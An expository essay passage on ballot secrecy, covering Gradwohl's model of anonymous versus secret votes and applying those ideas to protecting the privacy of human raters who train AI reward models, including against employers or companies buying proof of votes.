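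Publishing only the winner reveals less about how each member voted than publishing the totals. Suppose five members vote, and an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to choose A or B, independently of the others. Learning that B won raises the probability that a particular member chose B from 50 to 69 per cent, while learning that B won five to nothing raises it to 100 per cent. Unanimity is rare if opinion is evenly divided, but if each member has an 80 per cent chance of choosing B, about a third of votes will be unanimous.

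Kellogg Insight's *Happy Voters or Happy Outcomes?* (2014) describes a model by the economist Ronen Gradwohl in which this can change the vote itself. Gradwohl calls a vote anonymous if the organisers publish the total, and secret if they publish only the outcome. Corporate boards and university faculties often use anonymous votes, and Switzerland's Federal Council, the country's executive, uses secret ones.

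In the model, members want the right decision but also want to hide how they voted. If the vote is anonymous but the total is public, they may vote for the option they think is worse, because a less lopsided total reveals less about each of them. They have no reason to do this if only the outcome is public. They also tend to vote sincerely in an open vote, since nothing they do can hide their choice. Gradwohl concludes that anonymous voting gives the worst chance of a correct decision, though it may leave the voters happiest.

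The conclusion about open voting applies to people who dislike any exposure, whichever way they voted, but not where only one option carries a stigma. At Berkeley, for instance, the open vote led students to abstain or switch sides. Gradwohl's model also has only two voters, and Gradwohl says the effect practically disappears in a large electorate, where the total reveals almost nothing about any one person.

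Publishing only the winner makes a vote of 51 to 49 look the same as one of 95 to 5, but training an AI reward model requires the share of raters who chose each answer. Pooling releases these shares only after combining marks from a large enough group of raters. Each update must also combine many votes. If a website updates its totals after every vote, someone who knows when a colleague voted can work out the colleague's choice from the change.

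### Ratings that nobody can prove

Rokkan's second condition for a secret ballot, that voters must be unable to prove how they voted, applies to ratings too. If raters can download their rating history, an employer can demand to see it, and an AI company that wants a better place in a public ranking can pay raters for proof that they voted in its favour.

The simplest precaution is not to give raters a record of their choices. A system could also let them change a mark until a deadline, so that a screenshot would not prove what they finally chose. Randomised response gives some protection too, because a recorded mark for B does not prove that the rater chose B. But a buyer who pays for hundreds of votes can still get most of what they want. If each recorded mark has a 75% chance of matching the rater's choice, about three quarters of the marks will be as ordered.

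Preventing voters from proving how they voted can conflict with letting people check that the system works. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that people could submit encrypted votes and let software apply the disclosure rules automatically, in a way that anyone could verify. No administrator could then secretly read or alter individual votes. However, in the simplest such system, voters keep the secret number that seals their vote and can reveal it to show a vote buyer or an employer what they chose. More elaborate systems can prevent this, but they are harder to explain to the people who have to trust them.

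Software can't stop a supervisor from standing behind a rater who works at home, or a buyer from asking for a video of the screen. Election officials deal with this by requiring people to vote alone in a booth. A company could do the same for a few especially contested ratings, but it would have to bring raters to a supervised room, which would remind them that the company was watching.
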